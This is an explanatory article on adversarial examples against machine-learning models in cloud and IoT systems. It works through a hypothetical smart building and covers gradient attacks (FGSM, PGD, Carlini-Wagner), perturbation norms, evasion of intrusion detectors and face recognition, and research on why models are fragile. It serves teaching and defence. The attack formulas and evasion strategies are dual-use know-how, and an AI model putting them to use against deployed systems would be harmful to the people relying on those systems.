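# Adversarial examples against machine-learning models in cloud and IoT systems: how they work, how they are detected and how models are hardened

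## Machine learning in connected devices and cloud platforms, and who might attack it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while the input still passes for a normal one. In the textbook case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a program that recognised the original puts the altered version in the wrong category. The input can also be a temperature reading or network traffic, which passes for normal if the reading is plausible or the traffic still serves its purpose. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation.

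Researchers showed in 2004 that adversarial examples existed for the simple models inside spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them against neural networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. They counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

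Much of that work concerns pictures on a researcher's own computer. Connected devices (the "Internet of Things", or IoT), however, are often too weak to run a large model, so they send their measurements to a model elsewhere, which sends back an answer. Many of these arrangements are also cyber-physical systems, in which software reads sensors and controls physical equipment, so a wrong output can, for example, open a door.

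### One reading's route through a smart building

An office building might use three machine-learning models. One runs on a cloud platform and forecasts how much heat the building will need. A camera at the entrance uses another to recognise enrolled people and unlock the door for them. An intrusion detection system uses the third to label network traffic as normal or malicious at the gateway, the box that connects the building's devices to the internet.

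The building is invented, but researchers have studied systems like the ones in it. *Adversarial Attack's Impact on Machine Learning Model in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Vähäkainu, Lehto and Kariluoto, 2020) discusses attacks on predictive heating and camera-based entry control. *Event-Triggered GAT-LSTM Framework for Attack Detection* (Feng and Nekouei, 2025) describes a monitoring scheme for heating and ventilation in which a local unit tracks the equipment and a cloud model classifies suspicious sequences, though Feng and Nekouei tested it on simulated attacks. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that evaded intrusion detectors for IoT networks without inside knowledge of the models.

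At six in the morning, for example, a sensor on the third floor measures 19.4 °C and sends the value by radio to the gateway. The gateway bundles it with readings from other rooms and forwards them to the cloud. A program there adds the weather forecast, the hour, the day of the week and recent consumption, and passes all of this to the heating model. The model returns a single figure, the heat the building will need by eight. That figure goes back through the gateway to a controller, which opens a valve. The valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world.

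An attacker can tamper with this number at several points. Someone in the room can warm the sensor by hand or swap it for another. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor spoofing, altered firmware, device theft, the replay of old readings and compromise of the gateway among the exposures of IoT systems. An attacker who controls the gateway can rewrite every reading in the building at once.

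Attackers can also tamper with the weather forecast, which never passes through the building. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) models this kind of attack for electricity rather than heating. In the model, attackers change some of the external inputs to a load-forecasting server, and the resulting error affects decisions about restoring power.

The other two models are exposed in different ways. An attacker can alter the entry camera's input without network access by wearing something on their face in front of the lens. The intrusion detector's input is even more directly under the attacker's control, because it analyzes the traffic that the attacker chooses to send.

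*A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* sorts such threats by layer. It places fake data and replayed signals at the sensors, and adversarial attacks at the processing layer, where the models run. Both placements make sense, but they describe two stages of the same attack, because false data that enters at a sensor does its harm in the cloud.

Adversarial examples suit an attacker who can alter an input but not the controller, or who wants the building's logs to look normal afterwards. An attacker who controls the gateway could simply send the valve a false command. That is ordinary sabotage, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to traditional cybersecurity.

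### What the models compute

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The camera's model and the intrusion detector are both classifiers. The camera's categories are each enrolled person and "unknown". The heating model does regression, meaning it outputs a quantity instead of a category.

Each model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which engineers set by training. They run training data, which are inputs whose right answers (labels) they already know, through the model and compute the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Then they adjust the parameters to reduce the loss, and repeat. For the heating forecast, the loss could be the squared difference between predicted and actual consumption. For a classifier, the loss is large when the model gives the correct category a low probability.

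The gradient gives the direction of each adjustment. It is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Suppose the model is f with parameters θ, the input is x, the label is y and the loss is L(f(x; θ), y). The engineer computes the slopes with respect to θ and adjusts θ to lower the loss. An attacker with the same formula can hold θ fixed, compute the slopes with respect to x, and change x in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the slope for outdoor temperature is large and the slope for the hour of day is near zero, the attacker knows to falsify the temperature.

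Engineers keep some labelled inputs, called test data, out of training and use them to measure how well the model handles new cases. NIST also uses the term for inputs a model receives after deployment, so its glossary defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample" that makes a deployed model misbehave.

### What the attacker knows

Access to that formula is exactly what separates one kind of attacker from another. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels.

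In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. For the heating model, the attacker might be a former employee of the vendor who kept a copy of everything. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks because these show the worst that could happen and include adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs knowing what defence is in place.

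A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call this the most practical kind of attack because it uses interfaces that exist for normal customers. These interfaces vary widely in how many queries they allow. A cloud forecasting service may answer thousands from anyone with an account, whereas the entry camera answers one each time somebody walks up to the door, in view of anyone in the lobby.

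Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or may know which features it receives. Knowing the features matters a good deal when attacking the intrusion detector, because it typically classifies summaries of the traffic, such as packet counts and durations, rather than raw packets.

Keeping the model secret offers limited protection. Vähäkainu and colleagues point out that the features may appear in published work, similar data sets may be public, and the vendor may well have used a standard learning algorithm. An attacker can then train a surrogate, a stand-in for the target, and compute perturbations on it. This attack relies on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another.

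### Evasion and its neighbours

An attack that feeds adversarial examples to a trained model is an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, which happens earlier, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model during training. In model extraction, the attacker sends queries and uses the answers to recover the model's parameters or build a working copy. Model inversion uses the model's outputs to reconstruct a typical example of a category in the training data, which for the entry camera could be an approximate face of an enrolled person. NIST's taxonomy classifies evasion as an integrity violation and extraction and inversion as privacy violations, but one kind of attack can help with another. For example, an attacker who has extracted a good copy of the heating model can attack it as a white box.

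Evasion and poisoning are harder to tell apart in a building whose models keep learning from new data. In the heating scenario of Vähäkainu and colleagues, an attacker slowly feeds in false data until the data used to train the next version of the model have shifted, and the heating then fails when the occupants most want it. They present this as an adversarial attack, but in NIST's terms it is poisoning. Their entry scenario is clearly evasion, based on a 2016 experiment in which researchers wore specially designed glasses that made a face recognition system mistake one person for another. The 2020 article also uses older terms, calling poisoning "causative" and several kinds of probing "exploratory".

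The people behind documented evasion attacks appear to be mostly fraudsters. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verified identities for US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, many of them aimed at pandemic unemployment benefits. People wore masks or presented deepfakes and pictures of others. Vassilev and colleagues also report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of gradient calculations. Some of these attacks barely fit the strict definition of an adversarial example, because wearing a mask is not a small perturbation. None of the cases involves heating or building sensors, so the threat to the building above is a reasonable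 inference from experiments.

### How to read the numbers

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack and perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. A robust accuracy figure means very little unless the attack and budget are reported with it.

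Two recent studies of IoT networks report the same loss of accuracy under attack, 0.8 percentage points, but they tested different attacks, so the results don't show that the two defences are equally strong. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) reports 95.3% accuracy on clean inputs and 94.5% on inputs perturbed with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that uses the model's gradient. *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (2026) tested black-box attacks on models that learn continuously from a data stream. It reports 99.3% accuracy on clean inputs and 98.5% under attack for its best models, at the highest cost budget in the study. Neither result can be used to predict what a stronger or better-informed attacker would achieve.

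The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. Researchers often count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the rate need not equal 100% minus the robust accuracy. What counts as success depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack needs any wrong category, while a targeted one needs a particular category. Someone who wants the door to open has to be mistaken for an enrolled person, so going unrecognised is not enough. The heating forecast has no categories, so an evaluator has to define success with a threshold, such as an error of more than 20%.

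Detectors need separate measures. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of malicious or altered inputs that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious or altered. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

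The overall accuracy of the 2025 intrusion detector hides how poorly it detected man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker secretly relays traffic between two devices. On clean data, its precision for these attacks was 0.97, so its alarms were nearly always right. But its recall was only 0.30, which means it missed roughly 1,600 of the 2,317 attack records in the test, and this lowered its F1 score to 0.46. These misses barely affect the overall accuracy because the same test contained more than a million normal records. The detector recognised 98% of the normal records, but the remaining 2% produced over 21,000 false alarms.

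### The 2020 review and its recommendations

Vähäkainu and colleagues at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland reviewed the literature on these topics as they apply to cloud data platforms and smart buildings. Their article is a useful overview of the problem and of what looked promising in 2020. They ran no experiments, so their recommendations depend on other researchers' measurements.

They suggested defensive distillation, in which engineers train one model on the output probabilities of another so that small input changes have less effect. They also suggested adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs with their correct labels, and wanted it to draw on generative adversarial networks. In these pairs of neural networks, one produces artificial inputs and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. They thought that stacked denoising autoencoders, networks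 that learn to rebuild a clean input from a corrupted one, might remove perturbations before the model processes the input. They proposed ensembles of differently built models, so that an attacker has to fool several at once. They also wrote that, "at the very least", the defence should be separate from the controlling systems. They gave no reason for this, but a likely reason is that a single break-in could compromise both if the detector ran on the same machine as the controls.

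Some of these proposals have held up better than others. Vassilev and colleagues note an attack that works against defensive distillation, and count adversarial training among the few approaches that have lasted. The 2020 paper warned that strong defences can impose overhead that weakens the classifier, that open IoT data for research are scarce, and that researchers had tested the noise-removal methods mainly on standard image collections, so the results might not carry over to other kinds of data. For a building whose heating model reads temperatures and timestamps rather than images, the last of these warnings is the most important.

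## How a small change to an input changes the output

The attacker begins with an input x that the model classifies correctly and wants a different category without changing the input much. Write C(x) for the category that the model picks, y for the correct one and δ for the perturbation. The attacker's problem is then to

find δ such that C(x + δ) ≠ y, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and x + δ is a valid input.

‖δ‖ is a norm, a single number that measures the size of the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget. Validity means, for example, that if pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the perturbation cannot raise it to 1.3. For a targeted attack with target category t, the first condition becomes C(x + δ) = t. For the heating model, the first condition is that the error exceeds the chosen threshold.

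Two papers from 2013 set up the calculation differently. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and searched for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label, which measures how fragile a model is at a given input. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013) fixed a maximum distance and searched within it for the input that a detector would score as most clearly legitimate. They reasoned that a defender could slightly move the detection threshold to catch an input that only just crosses the boundary. This second approach measures how much harm a perturbation of limited size can do, and robust accuracy is a measure of this kind.

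### Measuring the size of a change

Most of the literature uses one of three norms. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁ to δₙ:

- L0 is the number of entries that are not zero, so it counts how many inputs the attacker changed. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, but everyone calls it one.)
- L2 is √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and the altered input.
- L∞, read "L-infinity", is the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|. It caps the change to each input and puts no limit on how many inputs change.

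The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations is smaller. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs. Changing every input by 0.05 gives an L∞ of 0.05 and an L2 of about 1.58. Changing a single input by 0.5 gives an L∞ of 0.5, which is ten times larger, but an L2 of 0.5, which is about a third as large. In the office building, a small L0 budget roughly describes an attacker who can reach one or two sensors, while L∞ fits an attacker at the gateway who can shift every reading a little.

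### Many small changes that add up

The simplest model that an attacker can fool this way is a linear one, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose a detector of this kind has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, and labels traffic malicious when the score is above zero. A malicious sample scores +0.8, and the attacker can change each input by at most 0.05. The attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, each by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, from +0.8 to −0.2, and the detector labels the sample normal.

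*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) generalises this calculation. If a model has n inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of m, an attacker who can change each input by up to ε can shift the score by up to ε × m × n. The L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, but its effect on the score grows with n. With ten inputs instead of 1,000, the same average weight and ε would shift the score by only 0.01.

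Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the individual changes mostly cancel out. If each of the 1,000 inputs moved up or down by 0.05 at random, the score would typically move by about 0.03, and a shift of 0.8 would be about 25 standard deviations from the mean. Szegedy and colleagues found the same difference with handwritten digits. A classifier still got about half of the digits right after random noise had made them hardly readable, while deliberate perturbations roughly a sixteenth as large fooled the classifiers every time.

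The argument may not carry over to larger models as well as the formula suggests, because high dimension makes the attack possible but doesn't guarantee it. The score of an unaltered input is also a sum of n terms, so it may well start further from zero when n is larger, and the attacker then has to change it more. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the formal argument unconvincing and describes classes of images on which linear models are not vulnerable at all.

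### Where this explanation falls short for deep networks

A deep network passes its input through many layers, each of which applies a nonlinear function. Researchers first suspected that this nonlinearity caused adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues described the examples as rare "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed them to the networks' nearly linear behavior. They argued that engineers build modern networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train, so an attack designed for a linear model should work on them too.

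Deep networks respond to small input changes largely as a linear model would. Using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a one-step attack that is exactly optimal for a linear model. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 raised a linear classifier's error in telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found further support by moving in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version. The network's raw score for the attacker's category rose almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9.

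But the linear explanation assumes more than an "almost linear" network. It assumes that the slopes at the original image also apply at the altered one. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that different linear formulas apply in different regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every point on a line where the formula changes. On several networks, the original and altered images lay in different regions, so the assumption did not strictly hold. This is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's correlation, since the output can still be nearly linear if the slope changes only slightly from region to region.

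A more serious difficulty comes from networks trained to resist attack. If excessive linearity were the cause, the resistant ones should be less linear. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that they are more so: the stronger the attacks used in training, the closer the loss came to a straight line around each input. The same paper proves a bound that helps to explain this. Writing ℓ(x) for the loss at x, and γ for the furthest that the loss departs from its straight-line prediction within the budget,

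|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

The first term on the right is the change that the slopes predict. A model is safe at x if both terms are small, so a linear function can be hard to attack if it is nearly flat. The linear detector above was vulnerable because it was steep. The absolute values of its weights add up to 20, and 20 × 0.05 gives the shift of 1.0 that made it misclassify the input.

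The sum explains how small changes accumulate, but not why training produces functions that are steep in directions people don't notice. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* attributes this steepness to a class boundary that lies close to the data, which in linear models happens when training overfits. Another explanation is based on the features the model has learned.

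### Three ways to compute the perturbation

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the digits is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x; θ), y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the step. The attacker can ignore the size of the slopes because, under an L∞ budget, there is nothing to gain by moving any input value less than the full ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the category they want and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The attacker must then move any values outside the valid range back to its edge, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls value-clipping.

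FGSM needs one gradient calculation, which takes about as much computation as training the model on one example. Its weakness is that it measures the slopes only at x and uses them for the whole step to the edge of the budget, although they can change along the way.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) measures them again after every step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ; θ), y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel started at 0.50, ε is 0.05 and a step takes the pixel to 0.57, projection sets it to 0.55. Twenty steps take about twenty times as much computation as FGSM, and attackers often repeat the run from several random starting points.

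Biggio and colleagues had already combined gradient steps with projection in 2013. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They described every such attack as an attempt to solve one problem, finding the perturbation in an allowed set S that makes the loss as large as possible:

max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

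A deep network's loss has many separate peaks within the perturbation budget, so PGD might stop at a low one. For each of five images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points and found that the peaks were far apart but very similar in height. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, so a model that withstands PGD has passed a hard test but has not been proved safe. Some of the perturbations they found pointed against the initial gradient, which a one-step method could never produce.

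Carlini and Wagner went back to the question that Szegedy and colleagues had asked, the smallest change that gives a chosen category t. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for category i, before conversion to probabilities. While another category leads t, g equals the size of that lead. It reaches zero when t ties for the highest score. Setting κ above zero makes the attacker continue until t leads by κ, which gives a more confident mistake. The constant c balances the two aims. If it is too small, the search barely changes the original image, and if it is too large, the search quickly reaches the wrong category without keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner therefore tried 20 values of c for each image, with up to 10,000 steps for each value. To keep pixels valid, they wrote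 each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searched over w.

Using raw scores instead of probabilities can reduce the distortion an attack needs. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of g, and the best needed about a third of the distortion of the worst, which was the usual training loss. When a network is very confident, a small change to the input barely changes its probabilities, so the slopes of that loss are close to zero where the search begins.

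They also ran the earlier attacks themselves and compared them with their own. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong category. Besides MNIST, they used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the average L∞ size of the successful perturbations, where 1 is the full brightness range, and the share of attempts that succeeded. The iterated method closely resembles PGD without random starts.

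| Attack (Carlini and Wagner) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Iterated gradient sign | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.010 (99%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |

Most of the gain comes from taking more than one step. The Carlini-Wagner attack was about ten times slower than the iterated attack and found only somewhat smaller perturbations, though the difference was considerable on ImageNet. An attacker who will accept any wrong category hardly needs either attack, because all three methods succeeded every time on ImageNet under that condition, with an average change of 0.004. The one-step method fails when the attacker needs a specific category.

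None of these attacks took more than a few minutes per image even in 2016, so computing time is unlikely to stop anyone who wants to fool a model once. It matters more to defenders, who may have to compute perturbations for every example in a training set. The three methods are still the usual tests. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) used FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner to attack small models running on microcontrollers.

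All three need gradients, which a black-box attacker doesn't have and some models lack. A decision tree, for instance, answers a series of yes-or-no questions, so its output changes in steps rather than gradually. *Wild Patterns* (2017) notes that an attacker can train a surrogate model that has gradients and attack that. Other attacks only need to query the model.

### What "unmodified" means for an image

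An ordinary digital image stores each brightness value in 8 bits, so it discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues started from the premise that a sensible classifier should therefore ignore changes that small. Some attacks work with changes of roughly this size. Carlini and Wagner could give an ImageNet picture any label they liked by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

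The experiments on digits used a much looser standard. A budget of 0.25 is about 64 times the precision of the image, and anyone can see the result. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it on the grounds that an MNIST pixel records little more than whether there is ink, and people can still read the digits easily. That is reasonable, but it tests whether a person would still give the same answer, rather than whether they would notice the alteration. The difference matters for the entry camera, because a guard watching the screen might recognise a visitor and still wonder about the odd pattern on their glasses.

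Norms are a poor measure of either standard. Nobody will notice if a photograph is shifted one pixel to the left, but the shift changes the values along every sharp edge by large amounts, so the perturbation is large under all three norms. A faint speckle that would be invisible on gravel can stand out against a clear sky, though its norm is the same in both places. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and Mądry and colleagues called for better ones. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) proposes a partial remedy, converting the image to a different colour space and weighting the L2 norm there. Researchers mostly kept the simple norms because they are easy to compute and compare. As a result, a claim of robustness within an L∞ budget of 0.03 does not cover a slightly shifted or darkened picture, which may lie far outside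 that budget.

### What it means for readings and traffic

Nobody looks at the 19.4 °C reading that the third-floor sensor sends to the gateway, so the size of a change can't be judged by whether a person would notice it. Biggio and colleagues proposed that the distance between the original and altered inputs should reflect the attacker's effort or the cost of the changes, and that its form should depend on the application. In spam filtering, for example, it could be the number of words a spammer can alter before the message loses its meaning. This distance only covers the attacker's limits. To pass for normal, a false reading also has to stay within the sensor's noise, the range of values the sensor could send, and the building's normal behavior.

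A norm designed for images captures very little of what makes a change to sensor data realistic. Suppose a cloud program's heating model rescales temperatures from −10 to 40 °C onto a range from 0 to 1. A perturbation budget of 0.05 allows an error of 2.5 °C, enough to turn 19.4 into 21.9. The new value is valid and plausible for an office, but a sensor accurate to 0.3 °C would not produce it by chance. Applied to the hour of the day, the same budget would allow a shift of more than an hour, even though the cloud program has its own clock.

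Small changes that together alter a model's output can also add up to a detectable shift, even if each stays within its sensor's normal error. If an attacker raises 100 readings by 0.3 °C each, every one of them could pass as ordinary error. But independent errors largely cancel in an average, so the average of all 100 would be about ten times further off than chance would explain. A defender who can predict that average from the weather and the previous day's readings could notice the shift.

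The number of inputs also affects how easy an attack is to spot. If a heating model receives only a dozen values, the attacker can't rely on many tiny changes and has to make a few larger ones, which are easier to spot. A model that receives a reading every minute from 20 rooms over a whole day has 28,800 inputs, so it is much more like an image classifier, where an attacker can make many tiny changes.

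With network traffic and files, some changes are impossible at any size. Biggio and colleagues, whose test case was malicious PDF files, treated the removal of content as unfeasible. They showed how to add such limits to the attacker's problem, for instance by requiring that a certain feature can only increase. They also added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate samples x₁ to xₙ, so that the attacker minimises

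ĝ(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

ĝ is the attacker's estimate of the detector's score, which is high for malicious samples. The function k is large when x is close to a legitimate sample, h sets how close it has to be, and λ sets how much resemblance counts. Their reason for the term was not stealth. A detector's output is unreliable in regions where it saw no training data, and an attack that wanders into such a region may get stuck there. But the effect resembles that of mimicry attacks, in which intruders make their packets look like ordinary traffic, and the term is a workable way to write "normal behaviour" as a formula. It has a cost for the attacker, who may have to change more of the sample to reach the same score. The altered traffic also has to obey the network's protocols and still carry out the attack.

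## Why models rely on superficial regularities

A classifier can score well on test data without having learned what its categories mean. Training and test images usually come from the same source, so a pattern that happens to accompany a category in the training images will also accompany it in the test images. Jo and Bengio (2017) hypothesized in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* that image classifiers can be so accurate and yet so easy to fool because they learn surface statistics of the images instead of abstract concepts.

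### Photographs with some frequencies removed

To test this, they needed pictures that a person would recognise as easily as the originals but that differed statistically. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the whole picture (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). One filter kept only the lower frequencies. The other deleted each frequency with a probability of 10%, and applied the same deletions to every image. They then trained networks on one version and tested them on all three. These are the error rates of a 200-layer network on CIFAR-10:

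| Training images | Unfiltered test | Low-frequency test | Random-deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low frequencies only | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random deletion | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on ordinary photographs made more than four times as many mistakes once the fine detail was gone. The largest gap between two test sets was 28 percentage points. Adding layers hardly helped. When trained on ordinary photographs, a 92-layer network had a gap of 20 points and the 200-layer network had a gap of 18. The pattern was the same for photographs of house numbers, but the gaps were smaller, up to about 8 points. Training on all three versions closed most of the gap, but Jo and Bengio thought it more likely that the network had become used to those particular filters than that it had learned any concepts.

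Jo and Bengio took the results as evidence that networks learn surface regularities rather than abstractions, but the results support a weaker claim. The network trained on ordinary photographs still classified about 77% of the low-frequency ones correctly, where guessing would give 10%, so much of what it had learned still worked on the filtered pictures. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019) makes the milder claim that such networks generalise partly through meaning and partly through surface statistics. Jo and Bengio also judged only by eye that the filtered pictures were still recognisable. They never attacked the networks, so their idea that adversarial perturbations destroy the surface cues was a conjecture.

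### Wrong labels that teach the right categories

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested the connection directly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued instead that a perturbation adds cues from another category, and that these cues are real patterns in the data.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

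E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for every input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary inputs but misleads it when an attacker changes those inputs slightly. Suppose a classifier receives two measurements with independent, normally distributed noise. The first averages +1 in one category and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second differs less between categories but is more reliable, identifying the category 97.7% of the time on its own, compared with 84.1% for the first. The most accurate classifier gives the second measurement 40 times the weight of the first and is correct 98.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts both measurements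 by 0.2 toward the other category, the first measurement's average falls from +1 to +0.8, which still indicates the right category, but the second's falls from +0.1 to −0.1, which indicates the wrong one. The classifier's accuracy drops to about 8%.

To find out whether real images contain features like the second measurement, Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
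2. For each training image, they picked a target category at random and computed a small perturbation that made the classifier choose it.
3. They gave the altered image the target's label, so that what a person sees as a dog might carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier on these altered images alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered ones.

The new classifier got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a subset of ImageNet it got 87.9%, compared with 96.6%.

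In a harder version, the target label depended on the original category, so every dog might be labelled "frog". Accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%, whereas a classifier that had learned from what people can see would have called real dogs frogs and got almost everything wrong.

The second classifier learned about real photographs from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target category, not just meaningless quirks of the first classifier. This makes vulnerability a by-product of learning to be accurate. It could also explain transferability, since two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and perturbations computed on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

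One objection, credited to Gabriel Goh, is that some visible, robust features may have leaked into the perturbations. Goh found that this leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy in the random version. It is a poor explanation for the accuracy in the harder version, where the visible features point to the wrong answer.

Preetum Nakkiran raised a different difficulty by constructing perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such cases exist. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) called them adversarial bugs and tried to measure how common they are. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points and checked whether a perturbation changed the copies' outputs too. When only small perturbations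 were allowed, a sizeable share of the successful ones affected only the network under attack, but when larger ones were allowed, most affected the copies as well. After random cropping, rotation and recolouring, ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, whereas 86% of the deliberately non-transferable ones went back to the correct label. An attacker who develops perturbations on a surrogate model therefore depends mostly on features that the surrogate and the target share.

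Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, rebuilding the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced fairly robust classifiers. This result has held up less well. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

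However, non-robust features are not necessarily superficial. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can alter without changing the rest of the animal. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that a truly useful feature should also help a network learn good general representations of images. Both positions are compatible with the relabelling experiment, which shows that non-robust features predict the label.

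### Too many dimensions or too little data

Other explanations are based on the number of inputs. In a space with many dimensions, almost every point in a region lies close to the region's edge. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and in a cube with that many dimensions, practically all the volume lies within 0.5% of the side length from the surface. If a classifier's category regions are similar, almost every image lies near a boundary.

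Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure those regions. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network was more than 90% confident that it was seeing, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and calculated over how many dimensions the resulting images spread:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λs are the variances of the images along their principal directions. The result is 1 if the images vary in a single direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in all of them. For a standard network it was about 3,060, and for real photographs of one category about 10. The network thus confidently accepts a vast range of inputs that no person would call a cat. In a simplified model that treats such a region as an ellipsoid, going from few dimensions to all 3,072 cuts the expected squared distance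 from a random point to the region from about 500 to about 50. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

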